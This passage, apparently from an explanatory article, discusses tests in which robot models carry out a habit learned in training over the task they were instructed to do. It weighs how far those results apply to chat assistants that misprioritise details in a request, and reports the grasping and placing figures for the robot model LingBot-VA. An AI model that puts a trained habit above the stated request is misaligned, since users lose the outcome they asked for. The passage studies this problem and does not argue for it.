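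These tests distinguish the instructed task from the old one, but the old task is a habit from training, not a detail in the request. A word such as "white" is also part of the primary goal, as the landlord's word limit is. Applying the results to misprioritisation in chat assistants therefore means extrapolating from robots to text and from a habit to a stated detail.

After training with the loss for locating the target, LingBot-VA, one of the robot models, brought objects to the right destination in 20.0 per cent of trials, up from 16.0. But it grasped the object properly in only 64.4 per cent, down from 95.2, and completed slightly fewer tasks than before.
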